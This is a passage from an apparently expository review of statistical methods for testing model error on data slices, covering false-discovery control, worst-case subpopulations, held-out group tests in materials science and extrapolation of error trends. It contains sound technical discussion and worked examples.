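Cherian and Candès apply a weaker standard to flagging bad groups, because a false alarm usually does less harm than a false assurance. They flag groups with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, and prove that it controls the false discovery rate in large samples if the groups don't overlap or if each prediction is scored only as right or wrong. The proof assumes the tester knows in advance the figure each group is compared against.

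Cherian and Candès tried this on 6,781 people scored by COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Earlier work had found that COMPAS wrongly labels African-American defendants high-risk more often than white defendants. Cherian and Candès searched combinations of race, sex and age for groups whose rate of such errors was at least 5 percentage points above average. With the false discovery rate limited to 10%, they flagged nearly every group of people under 25. Among African-American defendants, these errors were concentrated in the young, which a comparison by race alone would have missed.

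### Decoys

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) combines shuffling with a holdout set in a procedure called JANUS. The tester lists yes-or-no properties of the examples, such as "the question is long", before looking at the errors. For each property, JANUS calculates a gap, which is the error on discovery examples that have the property minus the error on those that don't. It then makes decoys by picking properties at random and shuffling their yes-or-no labels across the examples. A decoy has no real connection to the errors, so any gap it produces is due to chance.

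Write L for the number of real properties and K for the number of decoys. At a threshold t, the estimated share of false findings is

(L/K) × (decoys with gaps of at least t) / (real properties with gaps of at least t)

Suppose there are 10 properties and 200 decoys, and six properties and ten decoys pass a threshold of 25 points by having gaps at least that large. Since 5% of the decoys pass, chance should account for about half a property, or 8% of the six that pass. JANUS uses the lowest threshold at which this estimated percentage is 10% or less. A property that passes counts as confirmed if its gap on the holdout set has the same direction and is at least 10 points, with enough examples on both sides.

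Repantis and colleagues first tried JANUS on a task in which they had deliberately made some questions harder. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic, had to find a code in a document made of linked tables. Half of the 160 questions needed a single lookup, from project to code, and the other half needed a chain of three, from project to vendor to subsidiary to code. The model answered 102 questions correctly. Its error rate was 65% on the three-lookup questions and 7.5% on the single-lookup ones, and several of its wrong answers were keys from the middle of the chain.

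| Confirmed property | Error with it | Error without it | Gap, discovery | Gap, holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long chain | 65.0% | 7.5% | +67 | +48 |
| Long chain, indirect question | 72.5% | 24.2% | +55 | +42 |
| Long chain, indirect question, confusable rows | 70.0% | 31.4% | +44 | +34 |
| Long chain, confusable rows | 62.5% | 27.5% | +27 | +42 |
| Long chain, tables written as running text | 57.5% | 29.2% | +27 | +30 |
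| Needed rows near the ends of their tables | 22.5% | 50.0% | −25 | −30 |

The five properties with higher error all include the long chain, so they are better treated as a single weakness. The three largest gaps each shrank by 10 to 19 points on the holdout set, as one would expect if chance had helped make them the largest. Repantis and colleagues repeated the analysis with 200 random splits of the same answers. JANUS confirmed the long chain in all 200 splits, but it confirmed the combination of all three difficulties in only 132. Whether a weaker pattern is reported can therefore depend on which split is used.

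The team then used two public tests where nobody knew the true pattern of errors. On 150 questions from MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, the model's overall error rate was 44%, and SliceLine found groups with error rates of 55% to 57%. On 115 questions about long documents from LongBench v2, the overall error rate was 51%, and SliceLine found groups with error rates of 85% to 93%. JANUS tested seven properties on MuSiQue and 41 on LongBench v2 and confirmed none of them.

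This leaves open whether SliceLine's groups are really weak. Some were combinations of two or three properties, which JANUS had not tested on these benchmarks, and SliceLine had searched all the data without a holdout set.

In a separate analysis of LongBench v2, 20 of 34 properties had gaps of at least 10 points on the discovery set. The decoys eliminated all but one. The remaining one was a high density of names and similar phrases; questions with this property had an error rate 36 points lower than the others (p = 0.008). On the holdout set, the gap shrank to 5 points. Multiplying the p-value by the 34 properties gives 0.28, so Benjamini–Hochberg would have ruled out the pattern without any new data.

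### Does the procedure itself raise false alarms?

To count false findings, Repantis and colleagues shuffled the model's errors so that no property had a real connection to them, then ran the whole procedure. They did this 50,000 times for each dataset. The table shows the share of runs with at least one false finding when the target rate was 10% for both methods.

| Dataset | Benjamini–Hochberg, before holdout | JANUS, before holdout | Benjamini–Hochberg, confirmed | JANUS, confirmed |
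|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked tables | 5.4% | 11.0% | 1.4% | 3.3% |
| MuSiQue | 6.6% | 9.9% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 4.6% | 23.0% | 1.4% | 8.5% |

The holdout check removed most of the false findings for both methods, but JANUS produced more false findings on every dataset. Its high rate on LongBench v2 comes largely from having too few decoys. With 41 properties and 100 decoys, each decoy stands for 0.41 of a false finding, so a lone property passes only if it beats every decoy. If all 141 gaps are due to chance, the largest still belongs to a real property about 29% of the time (41 in 141), before allowing for ties and overlapping properties. Using 1,000 decoys lowered the share of runs with a false finding to about 10% before the holdout check and 3.7% after it.

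On the real data, Benjamini–Hochberg at the same target rate selected the same six properties in the linked tables and none in the public tests. The decoys therefore gave no advantage here over Benjamini–Hochberg, an established method that produces fewer false alarms, and Repantis and colleagues do not claim one. A tester with a fixed list of yes-or-no properties can use permutation tests, Benjamini–Hochberg and a holdout set.

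### When nothing is confirmed

The results on the public tests could mean that the model does equally well on all kinds of question, or that JANUS missed a real difference. To test whether JANUS would detect one, Repantis and colleagues simulated audits of the same sizes with one real pattern: the error rate was 40% on questions without a certain property and 5, 10 or 15 percentage points higher on questions with it.

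JANUS almost always missed real differences of 5 or 15 points. In audits the size of the MuSiQue one, it confirmed a 5-point difference 1.0% of the time and a 15-point difference 9.7% of the time. In audits the size of the LongBench v2 one, the figures were 0.4% and 3.8%. For about an 80% chance of confirmation, the difference had to be 36 or 37 points in the smaller searches and 46 or 47 in the LongBench v2 one. In an audit the size of the LongBench v2 one, JANUS is more likely to confirm a false difference when no real one exists (8.5%) than to confirm a real difference of 15 points (3.8%).

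More data would help, up to a point. The team estimates that, if half the examples have the property, a real difference of 15 points needs about 275 holdout examples for an 80% chance of passing the holdout check alone. The LongBench v2 holdout set had 60. A true difference below 10 points will usually fail no matter how large the sample is, because the procedure requires a measured gap of at least 10 points.

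Performance may therefore still vary between slices when a weakness is "not confirmed". A difference of 15 percentage points could mean 5% error on one slice and 20% on another, and a user with a limit of 12% error can accept only the first. JANUS also can't detect a weakness that nobody put on the list.

### The worst subpopulation of a given size

Another approach, from *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024), is to estimate the highest average error in any subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the inputs, without naming slices. The user chooses which features may define a subpopulation, such as age and race, or time of day and weather. A subpopulation doesn't need to follow a readable rule, and it may include only part of a group.

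The worst subpopulation consists of the inputs with the highest expected error given the chosen features, up to a share α of the total. The worst-case error, W(α), is the average expected error among them. Financial analysts use the same quantity to measure the average loss in the worst few per cent of outcomes.

Take a pedestrian detector whose error depends on light and weather.

| Conditions | Share of inputs | Error |
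|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 50% | 4% |
| Wet day | 20% | 8% |
| Dry night | 20% | 15% |
| Wet night | 10% | 40% |

Its average error is 10.6%. The worst tenth of the inputs consists of the wet nights, so W(10%) is 40%. The worst fifth adds half of the dry nights, and

W(20%) = (0.10 × 40% + 0.10 × 15%)/0.20 = 27.5%

The worst half consists of all the nights and all the wet days, with an error of 17.2%.

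A user with an error limit can look for the smallest α at which W(α) is within the limit. Li and colleagues call this value a certificate of robustness, and a smaller value is better. For a limit of 20%, it is about 38%, so the detector meets the limit on every subpopulation that makes up at least 38% of the inputs. For a limit of 12%, it is 82.5%. The detector's average error of 10.6% is within that limit, but a modest change in the mix of inputs could raise it above 12%.

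The certificate also covers changes in the operational profile. A new mix of inputs counts as a subpopulation of size α if no kind of input becomes more than 1/α times as common as before. With a certificate of 50%, the user could double the share of any kind of input and stay within the limit, provided the error on each kind stays the same. With a certificate of 82.5%, no kind may become more than about 1.2 times as common.

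The expected errors are unknown, and ranking the test examples by their own losses would bring back the selection bias. For any model with an error of 10% or more, the worst tenth would then contain only mistakes, giving an error of 100%. Li and colleagues therefore train a second model on one part of the test data to predict the loss from the chosen features. They use its predictions to find the worst subpopulation in the other part and estimate its loss, then correct that estimate by the average gap between actual and predicted losses in that subpopulation. Finally, they swap the two parts, repeat the procedure and average the results.

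Among four models that predict the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, for 4,788 patients, a simple linear model did about as well as the more complex ones, even on the worst 5% of patients. But for all four models, the error on small subpopulations was up to six times the average.

A study of satellite images gave some evidence that worst-case loss can help in choosing a model. Four models each identified land use correctly in about 60% of images taken up to 2013. One had the lowest average loss, but another, built on a network trained on 400 million captioned images, had a much lower worst-case loss. On images from 2016 to 2018, the model with the lower worst-case loss was right 56% of the time and the others 51% to 53%. In Africa, where all four did worst, it was right 38% of the time and the others 31% to 33%. With only four models and one dataset, the link between its lower worst-case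 loss and its better results on later images may be partly due to chance.

The main objection is that the worst subpopulation may not match any group that people care about. For the pedestrian detector, the worst 38% consists of every night and about two-fifths of the wet days, a mix that no city has. With many features, the worst subpopulation can consist of unrelated inputs, and Li and colleagues accept that their measure may be too cautious when some features naturally belong together. Cherian and Candès think such a worst case is unlikely to represent most real changes in the data. They prefer to give bounds for a large collection of possible changes, so that the user can look up the bound for the change that applies.

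Which slice is worst can also depend on the metric. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) examined a model that predicts deaths in hospital. Its average loss in each group mostly followed the group's death rate, which was 0.7% for patients under 30 and 4.1% for those aged 75 and over. The oldest patients were among the worst served when judged by loss, but their AUC was the same as that of the youngest, at 0.73, although the interval for the youngest ran from 0.64 to 0.80. A high loss in any slice, including the worst, may only mean that the outcomes are hard to predict.

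These objections matter less when the model passes. If the worst-case error at 5% is below the limit, then every group that the chosen features can describe and that makes up at least 5% of the inputs also has an error below the limit, including groups nobody named in advance. If the model fails, the user learns only that its error on some mix of inputs exceeds the limit, and can use the second model's predictions to decide which inputs to examine next.

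## Does a model still work on a kind of data it never saw?

Measuring a model's error on a slice requires test examples from that slice, and the training data usually contain similar examples. A chemist looking for a new class of superconductor has no examples of that class for training or testing. The closest substitute is a held-out group test, in which researchers remove a known class of materials from the training data, refit the model, and measure its error on the removed class. Materials scientists have run many of these tests because they often want predictions for materials that nobody has made.

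### Why random splits flatter a model

Most developers use k-fold cross-validation. They shuffle the data, split it into k equal parts called folds, test the model on each fold after training it on the others, and average the results.

The shuffling causes trouble when the examples come in families. Researchers who find a promising material often make many variants of it, with slightly different amounts of the same elements. Suppose a dataset has 100 families of ten near-identical materials. With five random folds, each of a material's nine relatives has about a one in five chance of landing in the same fold as that material. The chance that all nine do, leaving none in the training data, is about 0.2⁹, or one in two million. The score therefore measures how well the model predicts new members of known families, and is almost no evidence of how well it would predict a new family.

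Meredig, Antono and colleagues (2018), in *Can machine learning identify the next high-temperature superconductor?*, show how leaving a family of materials out of training changes predictions of the temperature below which a material superconducts. Yttrium barium copper oxide superconducts at unusually high temperatures, like many other cuprates, the family it belongs to. The model predicted a high temperature for it under random folds, which left plenty of cuprates in the training data, but a below-average temperature when the cuprates were removed. A chemist who trusted the first result might use the model to pick the next such family from a list of candidates, even though it would have missed the cuprates.

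The team also proposes running a nearest-neighbour model alongside the real one as an easy check. The nearest-neighbour model copies the answer of the most similar training material, so it can't extrapolate. It still did well with random folds on strongly clustered data, so a good score there may reflect little more than copying.

### Leaving out one cluster at a time

Ecologists already had ways to split data by known structure. For materials, Meredig and colleagues propose leave-one-cluster-out cross-validation:

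1. Rescale the features so that they all have a similar range.
2. Shuffle the materials and sort them into k clusters with k-means. This method starts from k random centres, assigns each material to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its materials, and repeats until the clusters stop changing.
3. Leave out one cluster, train the model on the rest and predict the missing cluster.
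4. Do the same for each of the other clusters.
5. Repeat for every k from 2 to 10, and report the median score and how much it varies.

Under this test, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) did no better than the nearest-neighbour model on superconductors. But it was the best of three models on steels and on thermoelectrics, which are materials that turn heat into electricity.

The result can depend heavily on k. On invented data with three tight natural clusters, the score dropped sharply at k = 3. A larger k splits natural clusters, so materials similar to the test materials stay in the training data.

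Cluster size is a bigger problem, because k-means puts no limit on it. Durdy, Gaultois and colleagues (2022), in *Random projections and Kernelised Leave One Cluster Out Cross-Validation*, note that clusters of materials can differ in size by orders of magnitude. If one of ten clusters contains 90% of the data, leaving it out means training on the other 10%. A bad score may then show only that the model had too little training data. One way to check is to train the same model on a random 10% of the data and see whether it scores just as badly.

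Durdy and colleagues' own solution is to transform the features before clustering. K-means can only draw straight boundaries between clusters, and a curved transformation can make groups separable that were not separable before. They use a radial basis function,

f(x) = exp(−γx²)

with γ set to 1. Only the clustering uses the transformed features, so the method works with any model. Clusters became more even for every way of describing the materials and for nearly every k, and fewer models failed to learn anything usable.

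That improvement is hard to interpret because it could come from fairer training sets or from clusters that leave more materials similar to the test data in the training set. The transformation also distorts distances, and Durdy and colleagues warn that more even clusters need not make more chemical sense. Running k from 2 to 10 produces 54 clusters, too many for an expert to inspect. Even a sensible cluster can contain dissimilar materials. In *Machine Learning for Electrode Materials* (2026), a study of battery compounds, the distances between members of the same cluster still varied a good deal.

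### How much the score can fall

Most of these studies report R², which compares a model's errors with the spread of the true values:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances of the true values from their mean)

R² is 1 for a perfect model, 0 for one that always predicts the test set's average, and negative for one that does worse than that. Jablonka, Ongari and colleagues (2020), in *Big-Data Science in Porous Materials*, advise great care with R², partly because several definitions are in use. The same errors also give a lower R² when the true values in the test group lie close together.

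Ottomano, Goulermas and colleagues (2024) compared random folds with the kernelised cluster test in *Assessing data-driven predictions of band gap and electrical conductivity*. They were looking for new transparent conductors, and their models took only a material's chemical formula as input. CrabNet is a neural network of the type behind language models.

| Property and model | R², random folds | R², one cluster left out |
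|---|---|---|
| Conductivity, random forest | 0.71 | 0.08 ± 0.26 |
| Conductivity, CrabNet | 0.67 | 0.13 ± 0.22 |
| Band gap, random forest | 0.70 | below 0 |
| Band gap, CrabNet | 0.73 | 0.47 ± 0.15 |

The conductivity models look useful in the first column and nearly useless in the second. But the clusters were still uneven in size after the transformation. One contained about 95% of all the oxides, so leaving it out meant the models had to predict oxides after training on hardly any. CrabNet had a better result for band gaps, but it had first trained on about 150,000 calculated band gaps, from which the team had removed only formulas that also appeared in their own data. Compounds similar to those in a left-out cluster could therefore have remained.

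Ottomano and colleagues then defined the groups by hand, using ten known families of transparent conductor, such as tin oxide with a little gallium. They left one family out of the training data at a time. A family counted as found if the model predicted high enough conductivity and a wide enough band gap for at least one member. CrabNet found nine of the ten and the random forest found four. This was a much easier test, because tin oxide with tantalum or tungsten stayed in the training data when the gallium version was left out. The test also included only real transparent conductors, so a model that predicted high conductivity and a wide band gap for every material would have scored ten out of ten.

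Neither result measures the model's "true" ability to extrapolate. A company that wants another variant of tin oxide can learn more from the second test, and one that hopes for an entirely new chemistry can learn more from the first. When groups are chosen by hand, people also know what was left out of training. Venetos, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Citrine Informatics*, describe commercial software that lets users define groups by their own labels, for example to keep all variants of one alloy in the same fold.

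### Seven hundred missing groups

In more than 700 held-out group tests, Li and colleagues trained models without any material containing a given element, or any element from a given row (period) or column (group) of the periodic table. They also held out crystals by symmetry, using three classifications of increasing breadth. They used three databases of calculated properties, with about 76,000, 146,000 and one million entries, and skipped any held-out group with fewer than 200 materials. The models ranged from decision trees to a language model that reads descriptions of crystals, and the main task was to predict formation energy.

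On the Materials Project, the middle-sized database, a neural network called ALIGNN scored an R² above 0.95 in 85% of the tests that left one element out of the training data. XGBoost, a much simpler model built from decision trees, did so in 68%. ALIGNN also scored 0.95 to 0.97 when the whole fourth, fifth or sixth row of the periodic table was left out.

An R² of 0.95 is still a good deal worse than ALIGNN's usual performance. With a random split, ALIGNN scored 0.996, which leaves 0.4% of the variation unexplained instead of 5%. If the energies in both test sets vary equally, the typical error at 0.95 is about 3.5 times as large. A user with a strict error limit would need to know the error itself.

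Symmetry made even less difference. ALIGNN scored above 0.95 on every test that left out one space group, the finest of the three classifications. A slight distortion can move a crystal into a different symmetry class while its atoms stay almost where they were, so removing all cubic crystals leaves many near-copies behind. When the team grouped crystals by structural resemblance instead, ALIGNN still scored above 0.95 on every family except the Heusler-like structures, where it scored 0.86.

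ALIGNN and the tree models can make predictions for an element missing from their training data because they describe atoms by properties such as electronegativity and position in the periodic table, which relate the element to its neighbours. A model that gives each element an arbitrary label has no such information. The language model treats element symbols as pieces of text, and it performed worst in most of the missing-element tests despite doing well with random splits.

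Hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen were the clear failures, with negative scores for hydrogen and fluorine. ALIGNN predicted energies that were too high for hydrogen and oxygen compounds, but its predictions still correlated with the true values, at 0.7 for hydrogen and 0.9 for oxygen. A chemist could therefore use them to rank candidates, and if a few true energies were available, a simple correction might remove much of the error.

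Li and colleagues traced the errors by training a second model to predict the first one's mistakes, then measuring which features it relied on. For these three elements, it relied far more on chemical composition than on crystal structure. The relation between chemistry and energy that the models had learned from other elements evidently didn't hold for them.

### Most missing groups were not far away

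Li and colleagues explain the pattern by distinguishing two ways a group can be new to a model. Any group missing from the training data is out-of-distribution in the usual, statistical sense. It is representationally out-of-distribution only if its members lie outside the region that the training data cover in the representation space. Li and colleagues argue that only groups of the second kind test extrapolation.

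To tell them apart, they compressed each representation into a two-dimensional map with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbours together. They then estimated how densely the training data surrounded each test material and counted a material as outside if that density was below 0.001.

| Missing group | Database | Inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnesium | JARVIS | 76% | 24% |
| Oxygen | JARVIS | 13% | 87% |
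| Hydrogen | OQMD | 13% | 87% |
| Fifth row of the periodic table | Materials Project | 93% | 7% |
| Materials with five or more elements | Materials Project | 92% | 8% |

The map also separated good predictions from bad ones among compounds containing the same element. Predictions for oxygen compounds outside the region had an R² close to 0, while those for the few inside it had an R² above 0.9. Magnesium compounds were generally easy to predict, but the quarter outside the region scored much lower than the rest. These differences are better evidence for the map than a separation between easy and hard elements would be, because a general difficulty with oxygen would have affected its compounds both inside and outside the region.

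The last row of the table is relevant to a dispute about large models. Other researchers had trained a model on materials with up to four elements and treated its success on those with five or more as an ability that emerges with scale. The map indicates that this was mostly interpolation. ALIGNN's error on these materials was even lower than on a random test set.

Adding training data had opposite effects inside and outside the region. For materials with five or more elements, more data steadily reduced the error. When fluorine was left out of training, going from 100 training materials to 100,000 made already bad predictions for fluorine materials worse. When hydrogen was left out in the largest database, the average error on hydrogen materials rose fivefold as the training set grew from 10,000 materials to a million, while the error on ordinary test materials kept falling.

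When the model was trained on only 1% of the hydrogen-free data, its errors on hydrogen compounds centred on zero. With more of this data, the errors shifted upwards, possibly because the model fitted hydrogen-free chemistry more closely at the expense of other chemistry. Li and colleagues leave the root cause open. All the added data were hydrogen-free, so the result is not evidence against collecting data on hydrogen compounds.

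### How far to trust the map

Materials in sparse regions had larger errors on average, but some had small errors, and some materials in dense regions had large ones. The map can therefore help explain why a whole test went well or badly, but using it to accept or reject a single input is harder.

The division also depends on choices that have little to do with chemistry. Reducing hundreds of dimensions to two can put materials next to each other that are far apart in the full space. The density at a point depends on the scale of the map, so the cut-off of 0.001 is meaningful only on this map, and a different cut-off would change the percentages in the table.

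A neural network's representation also depends on the property it is learning to predict. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar materials, found that a network keeps the features that distinguish a missing group if they matter for that property, and otherwise discards much of that information. The group can then appear in the middle of the training data. This is harmless if the discarded features are irrelevant, but if they matter only in the new group, the predictions will be wrong and the map will not show the problem.

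So "inside the region" describes one model's representation, and a second model trained on the same data could divide the same group differently. The finding that many missing groups are easy comes from measured errors and doesn't depend on the map, although the explanation for it does.

### Four ways to split one dataset

The effect of the choice of split is easiest to see when the data and the models stay the same. Sugiura and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning*, used 9,024 layered compounds, each made of a host material with atoms of another element slotted between its layers. Since the dataset records each compound's host, they could remove all the compounds that share a host without clustering. They object to clustering by features because whether a material is already known does not depend on how similar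 its features are to those of other materials.

They compared two models. One is a neural network that was first trained on a large set of molecules on surfaces, and whose parameters were then all adjusted to the new task. The other is a simple regression fitted to features from three such networks, which were left unchanged. The table gives the root-mean-square error in electronvolts per atom, with R² in brackets.

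| Test set | Adjusted network | Fixed features, simple regression |
|---|---|---|
| Random compounds | 0.063 (0.993) | 0.055 (0.995) |
| Compounds of unseen hosts | 0.120 (0.955) | 0.099 (0.969) |
| Compounds with extreme energies | 0.378 (0.914) | 0.205 (0.975) |
| All compounds of hosts with at least one extreme energy | 0.308 (0.918) | 0.199 (0.966) |

The two models perform almost equally well on a random split. On compounds with extreme energies, the adjusted network's error is nearly twice the other model's, because its predictions stay close to the range of energies in its training data. A developer who compared them only on random compounds would have had little reason to prefer the other model.

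The table also shows why R² is a poor way to compare performance across test sets. For the simple regression, the error doubles between the second and third rows, but R² rises slightly. This happens because R² measures error relative to the spread of the true energies, which also grew. Their standard deviation, calculated from the error and R², was about 0.56 in the second row and 1.3 in the third.

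Errors in the fourth row are slightly lower than in the third, although the fourth should be the hardest because both the host and the energy can be new. The two tests defined "extreme" differently, as at least 0.1 or at most −1.7 electronvolts per atom in the third row and at least 0.4 or at most −2.6 in the fourth. The fourth test set also includes every other compound of the chosen hosts, many with ordinary energies. Comparing the rows therefore can't show whether combining a new host with a new energy makes prediction harder.

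Only the second row gives a rule that a user could apply in advance, because a candidate's energy is what the model is supposed to predict.

Even there, the average hides clearly larger errors for two hosts, an yttrium oxide and graphite. The data contained few other yttrium compounds. Carbon was common, but graphite was the only electrically neutral host and the only one whose electrons spread across sheets. Counting examples of each element would have revealed the shortage of yttrium but not what was unusual about graphite. The dataset also lists graphite twice, with its layers stacked in different orders, so Sugiura and Mizoguchi grouped hosts by composition to avoid training on one version and testing on the other.

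### What the test says about the final model

After a held-out group test, developers usually retrain the model on all the data and deploy that version, which the test did not measure. *AstroBind* (2026), which predicts how strongly molecules stick to ice in space, left out each of 15 small clusters of ice in turn. The resulting R² of 0.90 summarises 15 models, each trained on 14 clusters.

The score from a held-out test is usually too pessimistic about how the final model performs on the groups tested, because the final model has trained on them. ALIGNN failed on oxygen compounds only when it had no oxygen in its training data. With a random split of the same database, its R² was 0.995. The held-out test is therefore not a reason to exclude oxygen from the final model's trusted operating range. A test that keeps other members of a known group in training gives a better estimate of the error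 on new compounds from that group.

Held-out scores can also forecast the error on a group that no one has data for yet, with the number of groups as the sample size. If the next ice cluster differs from the 15 about as much as they differ from one another, the chance that its error exceeds all 15 measured errors is roughly one in 16. The 1,429 structures don't improve on that figure, because structures from the same cluster are not independent evidence about a new one. The assumption that the next group differs no more than usual is reasonable for another piece of ice but doubtful for a chemist looking for something unlike anything known, since that group may behave like hydrogen rather than magnesium.

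The final model also trains on more data than any of the tested models, which may or may not help, as the hydrogen results show. Developers can check whether more data helps by repeating the test with fewer training groups. In *AstroBind*, training on five clusters already gave an R² of 0.88, so adding a fifteenth cluster is unlikely to change much.

A model that fails the test on a new group can still be useful for exploring that group. Meredig and colleagues cite work in which each new experiment tested the material for which the model's prediction was least certain. Starting from a very small random sample, this search found the cuprates in fewer experiments than an unguided one, even though a model trained without cuprates can't predict them.

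Testing the final model on something new requires data that arrive after training. Sugiura and Mizoguchi imitated this by training on alloys from the 2018 version of the Materials Project and testing on those added by 2021. The simple regression's overall error was 0.296 electronvolts per atom. The error was 0.151 for alloys within the range of energies in the 2018 data and 0.881 for those above it, so the overall figure depends on how many unstable alloys people added in those three years.

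## How far can an error trend be carried past the last sampled slice?

A held-out group test can only use groups that somebody has already sampled. The inputs a user cares about may lie beyond all of those groups in a known direction, such as toward larger molecules, hotter days or harder tasks. If the slices have an order and the error changes steadily along it, a tester can fit a curve to the measured errors and forecast the error on the next slice. Testers do the same with a language model's success on increasingly difficult tasks. But several curves usually fit the measured slices, and their forecasts can differ widely beyond them.

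### Two curves through the same points

Suppose an engineer has tested a pedestrian detector in rain of 1 to 5 millimetres an hour, with 1,000 photographs for each rate, and wants to know how hard it can rain before the error passes 12%. Write r for the rain rate. Two curves are

straight line: error = 2 + r

exponential: error = 2.61 × 1.225ʳ

| Rain (mm per hour) | Measured error | Straight line | Exponential |
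|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 4.0% | 3.9% |
| 3 | 4.9% | 5.0% | 4.8% |
| 4 | 5.9% | 6.0% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 7.1% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| 7 | not tested | 9.0% | 10.8% |
| 8 | not tested | 10.0% | 13.2% |
| 10 | not tested | 12.0% | 19.9% |

The line and the exponential both fit every measured error to within 0.1 percentage points, which is less than a tenth of the sampling noise in any slice, so we can't use the data to choose between them. But the trusted operating range ends at 10 mm an hour if we use the line and at about 7.5 mm an hour if we use the exponential.

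Forward validation is a way to judge how far such a curve can be trusted. The tester fits the curve to only the lowest slices, predicts the errors on the next one, two or three, and compares these predictions with the errors already measured there. The tester then adds a slice to the fit and repeats the procedure. The gaps between predicted and measured errors show how quickly the forecasts get worse with distance.

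A straight line fitted to the errors at the three lowest rain rates predicts 5.8% and 6.7% for the next two rates, and an exponential predicts 6.2% and 7.8%. The measured errors were 5.9% and 7.1%. When both are fitted to the four lowest rates, the line predicts 6.8% for the fifth and the exponential predicts 7.4%. The line therefore misses by 0.1 and 0.3 points one slice ahead and by 0.4 points two slices ahead, while the exponential misses by 0.3, 0.3 and 0.7 points. Both would pass most tests, but the line is too low each time and the exponential too high, so the truth may lie between them.

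These checks reach at most two slices ahead. At 7 mm an hour, two slices past the data, both curves are still below the 12% limit, so the engineer has some support for extending the trend that far. At 8 mm the curves fall on opposite sides of the limit, and more fitting won't show which is right. The engineer would need more photographs, taken where the curves are far enough apart to distinguish. A thousand photographs at 8 mm would usually be enough to tell an error of 10% from one of 13.2%, but a thousand at 6 mm would often fail to separate 8.0% from 8.8%.

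Forward validation also can't reveal a change that starts after the last sampled slice. If water begins to cover the lens at 6 mm an hour, the errors at 1 to 5 mm won't show it.

### A rule for publishing extrapolated points

Physicists face this problem when they simulate small quantum computers to make claims about larger ones. *Evidence of Quantum Machine Learning Advantage with Tens of Noisy Qubits* (Danaci, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of predicting a property of a quantum state. One processes the state on a quantum device before measuring it. The other, called measure-first, makes fixed measurements on many copies of the state and does the remaining processing on an ordinary computer. The team estimates how many copies measure-first needs to come within one percentage point of the quantum method's accuracy. It simulated measure-first methods on 5 to 15 qubits, the basic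 units of a quantum computer, but its claims concern 30 to 40 qubits.

The slices here are sizes, and the trend is in the number of copies instead of the error. The team assumes that

log₂(copies) = C × qubits + β

so each extra qubit multiplies the number of copies by the same factor, 2 to the power C. It fits C and β separately for each target accuracy, then runs forward validation one, two and three sizes ahead. It publishes points beyond the simulated sizes only if four conditions hold:

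- Forward validation is possible, with at least three target accuracies, at least three sizes for each, and at least one held-out prediction.
- There are at least 12 held-out predictions in total.
- At the largest simulated size, the typical miss is no more than a factor of two in the number of copies. "Typical" means that about 68% of the misses are smaller.
- The root-mean-square miss for the worst target accuracy is no more than 2.5 times the figure for all of them together.

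All 27 combinations of three measure-first methods, three kinds of noise and three noise levels passed the criterion, most of them comfortably. The typical miss at the largest simulated size had a median of about 13% and a maximum of about 50%, while the criterion allowed 100%. This may mean that the trends are very regular, but the study has no example of the criterion rejecting a bad one.

The error bands were less reliable further out. Bands meant to contain 95% of results contained 92% of held-out results one size ahead and 83% two or three sizes ahead. The claims at 30 to 40 qubits lie 15 to 25 qubits past the last simulation, and the criterion sets no limit on that distance. The published bands widen with size, but Danaci and colleagues state that these bands describe the uncertainty only if the assumed trend continues.

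How much an extrapolation error matters depends on the claim. With one kind of noise, the best method needed about 6 million copies at 15 qubits, and the number grew by a factor of about 2.8 per qubit. If that growth continued to 30 qubits, measurement would take roughly a year at one copy per microsecond. If the factor were 2.6 from 15 qubits onwards, it would take about four months. Measure-first would still be impractically slow, but the one-year estimate would be wrong. A much smaller mistake could invalidate a claim that an error stays below 12%.

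### What extreme value theory has to assume

Carrying an error trend past the last sampled slice requires an assumption, because there are no data there. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) explain in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* that flexible models such as neural networks extrapolate badly because they make almost no assumptions about how the data arise, so their behaviour is arbitrary where data are missing. Extreme value theory supplies a fairly mild assumption about the tail of a distribution, meaning its rare, large values.

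Take a high threshold u and look only at the values above it. For most well-known distributions, as u rises, the amounts by which values exceed it settle into a single family of curves, called the generalised Pareto distribution:

share of these values that exceed u by more than x ≈ (1 + γx/σ)^(−1/γ)

The scale σ sets the typical size of an excess, and the shape γ determines how heavy the tail is. If γ is negative, there is a largest possible value. If γ is zero, the tail falls off exponentially. If γ is positive, very large values remain fairly likely. A tester estimates both numbers from moderately extreme values and uses them to predict more extreme ones. If a share p₀ of all values exceeds u, the level that a smaller share p exceeds is about

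u + (σ/γ) × ((p₀/p)^γ − 1)

Suppose a model's error is above 50 units on 100 of 10,000 test examples, with σ equal to 10, and a user wants to know the error that only one prediction in 100,000 will exceed. A test set of this size is too small to measure that error directly.

| Shape γ | Error exceeded once in 100,000 |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 87 |
| 0 | 119 |
| 0.2 | 199 |

With 100 values above the threshold, an estimate of γ is uncertain by about ±0.2, so an estimate of zero is compatible with all three rows. The theory narrows the possible curves to one family, but the answers still differ by a factor of more than two.

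The prediction also depends on two conditions that the 100 values can't fully confirm. The threshold must be high enough for the approximation to hold, but raising it leaves fewer values to fit. Future extremes must also come from the same distribution as past ones, and a new mechanism or a warming climate breaks that condition.

### AI forecasts of record-breaking weather

Weather forecasting has produced the largest tests of prediction beyond past extremes, but researchers disagree about how to interpret them. In *Machine learning applications for weather and climate need greater focus on extremes*, Watson (2022) found only six studies that tested machine learning on events rarer than once every few years. Their results were mostly encouraging. In one, a river-flow model trained without any event rarer than once in five years still did well on floods rarer than once in a hundred years.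 But Watson warned that six studies were too few to generalise from, and suggested that developers set aside the most extreme events for testing before building a model.

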